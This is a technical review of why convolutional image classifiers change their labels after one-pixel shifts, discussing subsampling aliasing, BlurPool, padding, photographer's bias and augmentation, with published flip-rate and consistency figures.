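The theory predicts that equivariance disappears at the subsampling steps. Zhang tested this by measuring how far each layer of a VGG network departed from equivariance under every possible cyclic shift. VGG is an older design with a simple structure. This one had five blocks of convolutions, each followed by max pooling with a stride of 2, and was trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation.

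Equivariance was perfect in every layer before the first subsampling step. Just after that step, it held only when the shift was an even number of pixels in both directions. Each later subsampling step doubled the spacing between the shifts that preserved equivariance, from 2 pixels to 4, then 8. After five steps the spacing is 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, so equivariance is guaranteed only for cyclic shifts that return the image to its original position. In a second network with BlurPool, the departure from equivariance was much smaller and no longer rose sharply at each subsampling step.

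Azulay and Weiss looked for the same loss in networks trained on ImageNet. They attached new classifiers to intermediate layers of three networks, trained only these classifiers, and shifted the crop by one pixel. The flip rate was below 5% for classifiers attached to early layers and rose with depth. This fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the strides, because the signal in deeper layers has also passed through more nonlinear functions. The feature maps for one example picture suggest that sharpness matters too. In VGG16 the last map was blurred, and its sum seemed to stay about the same as the picture moved. In the two newer networks the responses were sharper, and the last map responded clearly when the picture was at one position and not at all when it was at another.

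Azulay and Weiss tested the effect of subsampling more directly by training two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 80%. When Azulay and Weiss tested them with the embedding protocol, the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant, even though it had never seen pictures of that size in training. This is strong evidence that the architecture can provide full invariance and that strides remove it in this kind of network. For larger pictures, the main obstacle to removing strides is the extra computation. Zhang estimates that removing them from the VGG network would multiply the computation by 4 in the second block and by 256 in the fifth.

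If strides are responsible, the effect should also repeat at regular distances. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, found this pattern in a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With pooling windows 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide, accuracy peaked at shifts that were multiples of the window's width and dropped between them.

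They also modified VGG16, which originally ends in layers with separate weights for each position in the feature map. Their version sends averages of the feature maps directly to the classifier. On enlarged MNIST digits, this removed most of the accuracy loss from shifts, but regular vertical bands of slightly lower accuracy remained. The largest loss was about 4 percentage points for 128 by 128 pixel images. Aliasing is a plausible cause of the bands, but the pooling windows are square, so it should produce a similar pattern for vertical shifts. Accuracy can also understate the instability, because an image that becomes misclassified after a shift can offset another that becomes correctly classified.

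In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much each layer adds to a network's total equivariance error, which is the rate at which the output departs from perfect equivariance as the picture starts to move by a tiny fraction of a pixel. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In transformers, cutting the picture into patches was the largest single source.

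ReLU is exactly equivariant when a feature map moves by whole positions, but not when it moves by a fraction of a position. A one-pixel shift of the picture moves the feature map by only half a position after one stride of 2, and by a quarter after two such strides. In deeper layers, ReLU is therefore no longer exactly equivariant to a one-pixel shift of the picture.

### Padding and absolute position

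Even a network with a stride of 1 can lose invariance at the edges of the picture. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing values with zeros (zero padding). *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) shows that this gives a network information about where an object is. Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same small picture in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a larger one. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by ReLU and global max pooling, learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly.

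If a filter copies each value one place to the left, a bright pixel in the middle of a row stays in the feature map, but one at the left end moves out of it. The maximum of the map therefore depends on whether the pixel started at the left end.

In deep networks, the effect extends far from the image border. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, still distinguished the two corners when the small pictures were 128 pixels from the border. Every pixel in a standard ImageNet input is within 112 pixels of a border, so position can affect features anywhere in the picture.

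Networks also use this information when it helps in training. Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to recognise whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, but put one class near the top of the picture and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test pictures with the same arrangement and 8.4% when the two heights were swapped. With wider padding, which lets every weight in the filter pass over every pixel, accuracy was 89.7% in both cases. On a subset of ImageNet, the wider padding raised ResNet-50's consistency from 90.21% to 91.36%, and adding BlurPool raised it to 92.75%. These scores come from random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels, so they don't show how much padding contributes to one-pixel flips.

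### Why the theory does not give a flip rate

Sampling theory can prove that an ordinary network with strides is not guaranteed to be shift-invariant, but it cannot predict how often a one-pixel shift will change the label. The theory concerns the features, and the label changes only if the features change enough to give a different class the highest score. How much they change depends on the learned weights and the image.

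A network could also learn to be stable without contradicting sampling theory. Azulay and Weiss note that training could produce filters that respond mainly to coarse detail, which would make the feature maps shiftable. But ordinary training does not directly reward this. Zhang tested a version of BlurPool in which training could adjust the blur, starting from the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 held up, but training moved the filter away from these more stable weights, and consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, even though the training pictures included random shifts.

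Other evidence suggests that training can still make a large difference. Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to have smaller equivariance errors. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly better than transformers, despite their design. BlurPool reduced the error of ResNet-50, but larger models, more training data and better training methods often reduced error more. Many of these models differ in several ways, so we cannot tell exactly from this comparison which part of the training was responsible. The improvement also depended on the images. Errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images of tissue and retinas, which look very different from the photographs in ImageNet.

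## One-pixel tests on trained ImageNet networks

Sampling theory cannot predict how often a one-pixel shift changes a label, so the rate has to be measured on trained networks. Azulay and Weiss ran the best-known experiments. In the abstract of their 2018 preprint, they named VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2. They reported that deeper networks failed more often, that biases in common image datasets made networks unlikely to learn invariance, and that networks generalised far worse than people.

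In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, Azulay and Weiss left out the statements about depth and about people. They also made the statement about learning more exact, saying that networks learn to ignore shifts only for images very similar to typical training images. The journal version gives results for six networks and adds a retest of networks that Zhang had meanwhile modified to resist shifts.

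### Flip rates for six networks

All six networks that Azulay and Weiss tested came already trained from two software packages. One package, Keras, supplied versions of the three original networks. Its VGG16 has 16 layers and labels 71.5% of ImageNet validation pictures correctly. Its ResNet-50 reaches 75.9%, and its 134-layer InceptionResNetV2 reaches 80.4%.

The test used 1,000 randomly chosen validation images and four protocols: the diagonal crop shift, embedding the image on a black background, embedding it with inpainted surroundings, and enlarging the embedded image by one pixel instead of moving it.

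Under crop shifts, the flip rate ranged from about 5% (around 50 of the 1,000 pictures) for the most stable network to about 14% for the least stable. With embedding on black, it ranged from about 11% to 29%. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points at a rate of 5% and 1.4 points at 29%, so sampling error is small compared with these ranges.

The mean absolute change in probability was about 0.03 to 0.09 across these tests, which is too large for near-ties to explain. If the prediction flipped for 29% of pictures and each flip moved the probability by only 0.02, the flips would add less than 0.006 to the mean. A mean in this range can also come from very uneven changes. If the probability changed by 0.5 for one picture in ten and by 0.01 for the rest, the mean would be about 0.06. The curves for single photographs, such as the Kuvasz, are similarly uneven, with abrupt jumps between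 some positions.

### The 30% figure

Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift or enlargement changed the label about 30% of the time for the more modern networks under the embedding protocols, with the photograph's shorter side at about 100 pixels. Other researchers often quote this result as a 30% chance that a one-pixel shift changes the output. Chaman and Dokmanić, for example, give this figure in their introduction without mentioning the protocol.

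At that size, a photograph of ordinary proportions covers only a fifth to a third of the canvas, and filler covers the rest. A one-pixel shift is also larger relative to the object, because it is 1% of the shrunken photograph's shorter side but less than 0.5% of the width of a picture that fills the frame. Both shifts are too small for a person to notice. The crop figures of 5% to 14% are the better estimate of how often a one-pixel shift changes the label of an ordinary photograph.

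### One design, two flip rates

ResNet-50 appears in both packages. Under crop shifts, one package's version flipped 6% of the time and the other's 14%. The gap of 8 points is about six times its standard error, so chance cannot account for it. The basic design is the same, so the difference must come from how the developers trained the network, how the package prepares the images, or small variations in the implementation. A flip rate therefore applies to a particular set of trained weights and the software around them, not to ResNet-50 in general.

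Two other tests of ResNet-50 agree better with the lower figure. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* reports a flip probability of 4.86% on the translation sequences of ImageNet-P, where each frame moves by one pixel. Shifman and Weiss measured 94.5% consistency under one-pixel crop shifts, which is a flip rate of 5.5%. The three tests used different pictures and directions of movement, so some of this agreement may be luck. About 5% to 6% seems a fair estimate for a standard ResNet-50 on full-size photographs, though another version can do much worse, as in the test that found 14%.

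### Blurring in ImageNet networks

Zhang's BlurPool, which blurs before subsampling, ought to reduce these rates. Zhang added it to nine ImageNet networks, trained them on the standard schedule, and compared them with the ordinary versions. The filters had two, three or five weights per direction, with more weights giving a stronger blur. Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network predicts the same class for an image at two random crop positions, on the 50,000 validation images.

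For ResNet-50, consistency rose by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points with the three filters. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised it by only 0.6 points. The strongest filter gave these results:

| Network | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.18% | 82.51% | 56.55% | 56.58% |
| VGG16 | 88.52% | 90.19% | 71.59% | 72.33% |
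| ResNet-18 | 85.11% | 88.25% | 69.74% | 71.38% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.56% | 89.49% | 73.30% | 74.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.20% | 91.31% | 76.16% | 77.04% |
| ResNet-101 | 89.81% | 91.74% | 77.37% | 77.92% |

The rise in accuracy surprised Zhang, because blurring removes information and might be expected to make recognition harder. The comparison with ResNet-101 is less certain. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) lists 90.6% for the ordinary ResNet-101 on the same kind of test. With that figure, the extra layers add 1.4 points, which is more than the weakest filter adds but less than either of the other two.

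A gain of 2.1 points means the share of disagreeing pairs fell by about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.7%. The two images in a pair are usually many pixels apart, so the scores are not one-pixel flip rates. The proportional reduction was similar on the one-pixel sequences of ImageNet-P, where ResNet-50's flip probability fell by 22% with the strongest filter, from 4.86% to 3.78%.

The table also shows that the 2018 preprint's claim that deeper networks are less stable does not hold for trained networks in general. Within the ResNet family, consistency rises with every increase in depth, from 85.11% at 18 layers to 89.81% at 101. Azulay and Weiss had compared three networks that differed in much besides depth. Their protocols also differed from Zhang's, so depth might still reduce stability for small embedded pictures.

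### The retest of the blurred networks

Azulay and Weiss tested three of Zhang's networks, with the five-weight filter, using their own protocols. When they embedded the pictures at a different size from the training pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. Their six ordinary networks had changed labels 11% to 29% of the time with embedding on black, so a network with blurring could be less stable than the best ordinary one. Some crop-shifted pictures also still produced jagged probability curves. Azulay and Weiss concluded that blurring is only a partial solution.

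They blamed ReLU, which can create new fine detail after each blur. Another possible reason is that Zhang left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unblurred to save computation on full-size pictures, so a one-pixel shift can already cause aliasing there. VGG16 provides a partial check because all its subsampling takes place in max pooling, and Zhang blurred every one of those steps. It gained 1.7 points, less than ResNet-50, so the unblurred convolution is probably not the main obstacle. The check is imperfect because VGG16's position-specific final layers add their own sensitivity to shifts.

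The gains were larger on small pictures. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with random shifts, the same filter cut the share of disagreeing pairs by more than half, from 3.4% to 1.6%. Azulay and Weiss also noticed this contrast with ImageNet. A remedy that nearly solves the problem on CIFAR-10 may therefore do much less for full-size photographs.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) reports average consistencies of 88.96% to 91.89% under cyclic shifts for four standard ResNets on the small images of CIFAR-10. These averages are identical, to two decimal places, to those Chaman and Dokmanić had published for the same four designs, so they are not independent confirmation.

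ResNet-18 was 90.88% consistent on CIFAR-10, but Singh and colleagues report only 84.35% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of ten. When classes are narrower and more numerous, there are more similar labels that the network can switch to after a small disturbance. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, has many more of these. Any flip rate therefore depends partly on how finely the classes are divided, as well as on how much the features change.

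### The objection that the tests change more than position

Gunasekar objected that the embedding test used shrunken photographs with borders, which were unlike the images the networks were trained on. A high flip rate might therefore be due more to this difference than to the shift.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) had made a similar complaint in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. They were examining the theory that deep networks classify images well because training makes them stable to small, smooth deformations. The results on one-pixel shifts seemed to contradict this theory. They replied that the earlier tests had either produced images with very different statistics from the training set or cropped the image. Cropping removes part of the scene, so it is not a smooth deformation.

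Their own deformations keep the border of the frame fixed and displace only the interior. This avoids losing content but makes it impossible to move the whole picture by one pixel. The method therefore measures a related property, sensitivity to smooth distortions, and cannot replace a shift test.

Another reason Gunasekar preferred a different measure is that a flip rate counts every change of label, even from one wrong answer to another. ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of validation pictures, so a flip rate of 6% could in principle come entirely from pictures it already gets wrong. Comparing accuracy before and after a shift gives those pictures less weight.

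Shifts can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, at least in XCiT-Nano, the small vision transformer. Michaeli and Soudry report that it labelled 70.4% of unshifted pictures correctly. Its adversarial accuracy, the share of pictures it labelled correctly under all 169 whole-pixel cyclic shifts, was 50.9%. The network therefore labelled 19.5% of all pictures correctly when unshifted but wrongly after at least one shift. This worst-case figure covers shifts of up to six pixels, so it does not give the share of one-pixel flips that spoil a correct answer. It does show that instability is not confined to pictures the network could not recognise anyway.

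### Flips under crop shifts

The objection about borders and shrinking does not apply to crop shifts. Unfamiliar borders can explain why the embedding rates are higher than the crop rates, but not why the crop rates are well above zero. Azulay and Weiss chose their crops by a rule used in training and still found flip rates of 5% to 14%. Gunasekar describes the test pictures in both Azulay and Weiss's study and Zhang's as padded and resized, but Zhang used shifted crops for ImageNet because they match ordinary training and testing more closely.

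The objection about cropping is harder to dismiss, because even the thin strip of new pixels can affect the result. Shifman and Weiss tested networks designed to withstand cyclic shifts and found that realistic one-pixel shifts could still fool them 11% of the time. A guarantee for cyclic shifts does not cover realistic shifts, because these bring in new content at the edge.

Tests with larger crop shifts suggest the same. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* extends Chaman and Dokmanić's idea of choosing among the possible subsampling grids, using a small trained network to make the choice. With this method, a ResNet-18 with wrap-around convolutions was 100% consistent under cyclic shifts. With ordinary padding and crop shifts of up to 32 pixels, the method raised ResNet-50's consistency only from 89.2% to 91.43%. Much of the remaining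 disagreement presumably comes from the edges, where content changes and padding reveals position.

On CIFAR-10, the split between subsampling and other causes is more even. In Chaman and Dokmanić's tests with ordinary padding and random crops, ResNet-18 classified the two images differently in 9.2% of pairs that differed by a shift of a few pixels. Having the network choose its subsampling grid by energy reduced this to 4.9%, removing nearly half of the disagreement.

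Crop shifts therefore show that trained networks change their labels on ordinary photographs after a change that nobody would notice. This failure is what matters to a user of the classifier, whether the new position or the new strip of pixels causes it. Crop shifts alone do not show how much each contributes.

### Flips under cyclic shifts

Cyclic shifts lose no content, so the objection about cropping does not apply to them. On ImageNet, Chaman and Dokmanić measured 80.39% consistency for a ResNet-18 with wrap-around convolutions. Blurring raised it to between 84.35% and 87.88%, depending on the filter. Selecting the subsampling grid by energy instead raised it to 100%.

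The fixed subsampling grid must have caused the flips, rather than the seam that a cyclic shift puts in the middle of the picture. Wrap-around convolutions join opposite edges even in the unshifted picture, so the shift only moves the seam. The networks with energy-based sampling received the same pictures, and their predicted labels did not change.

This is good evidence about the cause, but weak evidence about how often one-pixel flips occur in normal use, because the shifts extended up to 32 pixels and Chaman and Dokmanić had trained the networks without any shifted pictures. Transformers also have the weakness. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, the standard XCiT-Nano had a consistency of 83.7% under whole-pixel cyclic shifts and 82.0% under half-pixel shifts. Their alias-free version reached 98.7% under half-pixel shifts.

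### Invariance for any image

A defender of the embedding test can also accept that its pictures are unlike the training set but argue that this doesn't matter, because full invariance should hold for any image. Azulay and Weiss's result refutes the old assumption that the convolutional architecture provides invariance by itself, and the 15% flip rate in the retest refutes it for the blurred networks too.

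The argument gives someone who expects only partial invariance no reason to change their mind. Gunasekar wanted to know how well networks handle shifted versions of the pictures they normally receive, and called the results complementary to the earlier work. The 30% figure measures how far these networks are from full invariance on one unusual kind of picture. The dispute is mostly about people treating it as a rate for photographs in general.

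Azulay and Weiss warned that guaranteeing full invariance for every input might reduce accuracy on datasets where photographers place objects in predictable ways. Later results are mixed. In tests by Chaman and Dokmanić, who trained without shifts, choosing the grid by energy raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%. The same method lowered XCiT-Nano's accuracy from 70.4% to 68.4%, while Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free design kept it about the same, at 70.5%.

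## Photographer's bias: which images are sensitive

Shifting the crop by one pixel changes the label a classifier gives to roughly 5% to 14% of ImageNet pictures. Azulay and Weiss found that some kinds of picture almost never change label, while others do so nearly a third of the time. They attribute this difference to photographer's bias, the tendency of photographers to center the subject and show it at a typical size.

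### How the bias could limit what a network learns

A network trained to give the same label to crops shifted by one pixel can learn smooth filters, which make the feature maps of any picture shiftable, or responses that are stable only for the kinds of picture in the training set. Either solution can bring the training error to zero, and Azulay and Weiss point out that minimizing this error does not favor the more general one.

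A classifier that learns translation invariance from its training images becomes only partially invariant. Suppose nearly all the training photographs of a dog breed are centred close-ups of the face. The classifier should then give a new close-up the same label after a one-pixel shift, but it might change the label of a photograph of the same dog taken from across a park.

There is good evidence that datasets have this bias and that unusual pictures are less stable. The evidence that the bias causes the instability is much weaker.

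### Centring and size in common datasets

Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers. The position of the eyes shows where the face is, and the distance between them shows how large it is. Almost all the photographs were centred close-ups. They also ran chi-squared tests, which compare observed counts with expected ones, across all ImageNet categories and concluded that the dataset is extremely biased in the sizes and locations of its objects. However, a chi-squared test on many pictures can detect even a slight bias, so a positive result does not show how strong the bias is.

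Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured its strength with the rectangles that annotators had drawn around ImageNet's objects. For each class they calculated two averages:

centre score = average of 1 − max(|x − ½|, |y − ½|)

size score = average of (h · w) / (H · W)

Here x and y give the centre of the object as fractions of the picture's width and height, h and w are the height and width of the object's rectangle, and H and W are those of the picture. An object exactly in the middle has a centre score of 1. Most classes had high centre scores, and objects were rarely in the corners. The average size score was about 0.5, so the rectangle typically covers about half the picture. "Toyshop" had the highest score on both measures, "volleyball" had the lowest centre score, and "balance beam" had the lowest size score.

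The two scores partly measure the same thing, because a large object has little room to be off-centre. A rectangle with the picture's proportions and half its area is 71% as wide as the picture. If it lies entirely inside the frame, its centre can be at most 15% of the picture's width from the middle, so its centre score is at least 0.85.

Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, found the same pattern in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators marked each object's position. Their heatmaps show objects concentrated in the middle of the images and seldom near the edges. They suggest that people centre what they photograph partly because the eye sees sharply only in the centre of its view.

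They also tested off-centre objects by taking 100 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of ten classes, and shifting them cyclically until the object was at the border. VGG-16 labelled 70.8% of the ordinary test set correctly but only 7% of the shifted pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 5%. Even with only 100 pictures, chance cannot explain drops this large.

This loss has little to do with one-pixel sensitivity, because small shifts barely changed the results and accuracy collapsed only when the object came close to the border. Szabó and Horváth blame zero padding. When they trained VGG-16 on the same centred photographs but with wrap-around padding, it labelled 66% of the border pictures correctly. The test favours that network, because wrap-around padding suits cyclic shifts, but it still shows that centred training pictures need not make a network fail at the border, and that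 the failure here depended on combining them with zero padding.

### Flip rates for smaller pictures

Azulay and Weiss repeated the test with pictures embedded at a range of sizes to see whether flip rates were higher under the embedding protocol because of the objects' unfamiliar size or because of something in the protocol itself. Near 220 pixels, close to the 224-pixel input size of VGG16 and ResNet-50, the label changed about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% near 100 pixels in the more modern networks. In their 2018 preprint, enlarging a picture's width from 100 to 101 pixels changed the label in almost 40% of cases.

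The rate near 220 pixels is within the range for crop shifts, so embedding does not make a network much less stable when the picture is close to its usual size. Photographer's bias predicts the rise at smaller sizes, but a small embedded picture has other disadvantages, such as the loss of fine detail.

A small picture also covers fewer positions in the last feature map. With a total stride of 32, a picture 224 pixels wide spans seven positions, and one 100 pixels wide spans about three. The final average then depends on roughly nine values from the smaller picture instead of 49, so a change in any one of them has more effect. A network trained on small objects might therefore still be less stable on small pictures than on large ones.

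### Typical and atypical pictures

Azulay and Weiss avoided these complications in a second experiment, which used ordinary crops. They scored 1,000 random validation pictures by how closely each resembled the training set. They passed a picture through ResNet-50, took the features just before the final layer, and found the ten training pictures with the most similar features. The picture's typicality is the average similarity to those ten:

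typicality(I) = (1/10) Σⱼ corr(v(I), v(Iⱼ))

where v(I) is the feature vector of picture I, the Iⱼ are its ten nearest neighbours, and corr is the normalised correlation, which is higher for vectors with more similar patterns of values. A close-up with a dog's face in the centre had a high score. A dog photographed at a distance, among several other objects, had a low one.

They then shifted each crop by one pixel. For the most typical pictures, both the flip rate and the mean absolute change were close to zero. For the least typical, the flip rate approached 30%. This was as high as for small embedded pictures, even though these crops had no borders and were made the same way as the training crops. Three different networks gave similar curves. Networks with Zhang's BlurPool showed the same pattern, with flip rates of up to 20% for atypical pictures.

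Shifting a typical picture by one pixel almost never changed the networks' predictions, even though the networks use strides. Training had evidently made them partly invariant to translation, but the benefit varied greatly between pictures.

But typicality measures a photographer's composition only indirectly. Strange lighting, motion blur or an unusual breed could give a photograph of a dog a low typicality score, even if the dog is centred and fills the frame. The experiment shows that classifications are less stable for pictures unlike the training set, but it doesn't show which differences matter.

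### Why centring cannot be the whole explanation

Under the standard ImageNet procedure, random cropping places a terrier from the exact centre of a photograph at every one-pixel offset up to 16 pixels from the centre of the crop in each direction. This gives the network ample opportunity to learn that neighbouring positions have the same label. The centring of objects in the original photographs therefore cannot explain why the network's output changes when an object near the middle of the frame shifts by one pixel.

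Cropping does much less to correct a bias in size. A crop can make an object fill more of the frame or cut part of it off, but it cannot make a whole object fill less of the frame. Small objects therefore remain rare unless photographers supplied them or engineers added shrunken copies. Cropping also cannot add surrounding objects that were not in the photograph. If photographer's bias explains one-pixel sensitivity, it must do so mostly through size and composition.

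An experiment by Fatima and colleagues supports the emphasis on size. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, used software to fill the gaps, and pasted the objects back at chosen sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. For objects 112 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, ResNet-50's accuracy was 72.4% in the centre and 70.2% in the corner. For objects 56 pixels wide, the figures were 45.8% and 36.7%. Halving the width of a centred object lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, compared with about two for moving the larger object to the corner.

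These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a one-pixel shift would change the label. They also raise a problem for the hypothesis, because small objects are harder to recognise, and a network may be unstable on them for that reason alone.

### The difficulty objection

Even a small disturbance can change the label of a picture that the network finds hard, because two classes have nearly equal scores. Write m for the lead of the top class, meaning its score minus the score of the runner-up, before the network converts scores into probabilities. If a shift changes this lead by d, the runner-up overtakes when

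m + d < 0

A one-pixel shift could change the predicted class more often for atypical pictures either because it changes their scores more, as the photographer's-bias hypothesis implies, or because their top two scores are closer to begin with. If closer scores are the whole explanation, the network has learned to be equally invariant to shifts for all pictures, and the prediction changes where the top two scores were already close.

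The mean absolute change that Azulay and Weiss measured was also higher for atypical pictures, so the flips were not all near-ties. This does not settle the matter, because the same change in scores moves a probability much further when the network is undecided. With only two classes, the probability of the top class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If a shift reduces the lead m by 1, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.97, while a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.36 and the label flips. The probability changes about 14 times as much in the second case, even though m changes by the same amount. Comparing the changes in m would be more informative.

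The typicality score also fits both explanations. ResNet-50 learned features that tell the classes apart, so pictures of the same class tend to have similar features. A new picture that closely matches ten training pictures probably lies well inside the region of one class, where the lead is large. The agreement between the three networks fits both explanations too. They trained on the same biased photographs, as Azulay and Weiss stress, but pictures that are hard for one network also tend to be hard for others.

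One result is modest evidence against difficulty as the full explanation. Azulay and Weiss also used a network's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, to predict how sensitive different networks would be to a one-pixel change. Confidence predicted sensitivity, but the link seemed weaker than for typicality. If only closeness to a tie mattered, confidence should be the better predictor, since it measures that closeness more directly. However, overconfident networks give probabilities near 1 even on some pictures they get wrong, and typicality, as an average over ten neighbours, may be a less noisy measure of difficulty.

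Comparing models gives the difficulty account some support. Shifman and Weiss observe that a model's accuracy contributes to the stability of its labels, as we would expect if better models have larger leads.

Researchers could group pictures by how far an existing network's top class leads the runner-up before the shift, then check whether atypical pictures within each group still change label more often. If they did, something other than a small lead would have to contribute to the difference. The cause could still be the photographers' habits or some other feature of unusual pictures.

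### An experiment that could separate bias from difficulty

A decisive test would vary only the photographer's bias. Researchers could render or paste the same objects onto the same backgrounds to make two sets of images, one with the objects large and centred and the other with them small, off-centre and surrounded by other things. They would train one network on each set, using the same architecture and augmentation, and then measure both networks' sensitivity to one-pixel crop shifts on both kinds of image.

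If photographer's bias is the cause, each network should be more stable than the other on the kind of picture it trained on. If difficulty is the cause, both networks should be less stable on small objects, by about the same amount. Both causes could also act together, so the researchers would need to record the change in the lead as well as the flips. A network trained on small objects will probably recognise them better and so have larger leads on them, even if it is no better at ignoring shifts.

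No published study appears to have run this full experiment on image classifiers. Szabó and Horváth came close, with a simpler task and much larger movements. They pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet backgrounds and trained U-Nets, networks that label every pixel, to find and identify the digits. They trained some networks with the digits near the centre and others with the digits near the edges, then tested each on the opposite arrangement. The average error score rose about 1.9 times for the networks trained at the edges and more than 16,000 times for those trained at the centre.

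Here a bias in the training positions clearly caused the failure, since the digits were the same in both arrangements. But with wrap-around padding, the error scores stayed below 0.002 in every test, compared with about 7 in the worst case with zero padding. The experiment therefore shows that centring has a strong effect near the border, but it does not test one-pixel shifts elsewhere in the frame.

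Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, did test one-pixel shifts, but with detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. They compared detectors trained on COCO with detectors retrained on DOTA, a collection of aerial images in which no photographer has arranged the objects. They embedded each test picture on a black background at four positions within one pixel of each other. Then they searched for the choice of positions that gave the best average precision over the whole test set, and for the choice that gave the worst. Average precision is a standard detection score out of 100, and here a box had to overlap the true one by at least half to count. The gap between the best and worst scores measures sensitivity:

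| Detector | Gap on COCO | Gap on aerial images |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 8.1 | 5.8 |

All three detectors were more stable on the aerial images, but only CenterNet improved much. Manfredi and Wang concluded that photographer's bias does not seem to be a major factor. Their comparison is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis, but the two datasets also differ greatly in their classes and kinds of picture. A detector can also lose points because its box moves, even when its label stays the same. Aerial images remove the bias in position more thoroughly than the bias in size, since cars seen from similar heights look about equally large. Developers usually start detectors from weights trained on ImageNet, so the bias in its photographs may still have had some effect.

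Computer graphics allow much tighter control over the training images. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories against a constant background. They varied the lighting at random and drew the camera's position, direction and field of view at random from fixed ranges, so the objects appeared all over the frame and at many sizes. They then searched for small camera movements that would make a network fail on images it had labelled correctly. For ResNet-18, the search succeeded on 71% of the images, with an average change of only 1.83% in the camera settings.

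Removing the bias clearly did not make these networks stable under small changes of view. However, the search looked for the most harmful movement, and a moving camera changes perspective as well as position. The search also succeeded on 53% of the images for Chaman and Dokmanić's shift-invariant design, so many of the failures probably had little to do with translation. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera positions that led to ordinary errors. This fits the idea that a network trained evenly on all views is not especially weak at any of them, although its labels may still be easy to change at every view.

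## Does training on shifted images stop the label changes?

Madan and colleagues searched for the most harmful camera movement, which is a hard test. Ordinary training on shifted pictures may do better on an easier one. Several groups have measured how much this training helps by training the same network with and without shifted pictures.

### Training with and without shifts on CIFAR-10

The supplement to *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* contains the simplest comparison. Zhang trained a 13-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts, then did the same with BlurPool, which blurs feature maps before subsampling. The strongest blur had seven weights per direction. He also trained DenseNet, a newer design, in the same four ways. DenseNet subsamples only twice, with average pooling, while the VGG network subsamples five times, with max pooling. Consistency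 here compares the labels a network gives to two random cyclic shifts of the same picture.

| Network | Shifts in training | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, shifted | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary | No | 91.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| VGG, ordinary | Yes | 93.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| VGG, strongest blur | No | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| VGG, strongest blur | Yes | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.8% |
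| DenseNet, ordinary | No | 93.0% | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| DenseNet, ordinary | Yes | 94.4% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| DenseNet, strongest blur | No | 94.5% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet, strongest blur | Yes | 94.5% | 94.6% | 98.9% |

Training on shifted pictures reduced the label changes but did not stop them. The ordinary VGG network gave different labels to the two pictures in 11.9% of pairs without this training and in 3.4% with it. The training also closed the gap in accuracy between shifted and unshifted pictures, so comparing accuracy alone would miss the remaining label changes.

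With blurring and no shifted training images, the labels disagreed in only 1.9% of pairs, and with both blurring and augmentation they disagreed in 1.2%. Augmentation alone had therefore left some instability that a change of architecture could remove. This change slightly reduced accuracy in the VGG network but not in DenseNet. The ordinary DenseNet was also more stable than the ordinary VGG network, as sampling theory would suggest for a network with fewer subsampling steps.

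Blurring had a clearer advantage when an adversary chose the shift. Zhang measured adversarial accuracy, which requires a correct label at every allowed shift, over up to all 1,024 cyclic shifts of a 32 by 32 image. The VGG network with the strongest blur, trained without shifted images, had higher adversarial accuracy than the ordinary VGG network trained with them. On random shifts, the ordinary network trained with shifted images was slightly more accurate.

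### Pictures unlike the training pictures

Chaman and Dokmanić tested augmentation under favourable conditions, using cyclic shifts in both training and testing. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on shifted pictures raised consistency from 90.88% to 97.84%. A network with a five-weight blur, trained without shifts, reached 98.19%. Both networks labelled about 94% of unshifted pictures correctly.

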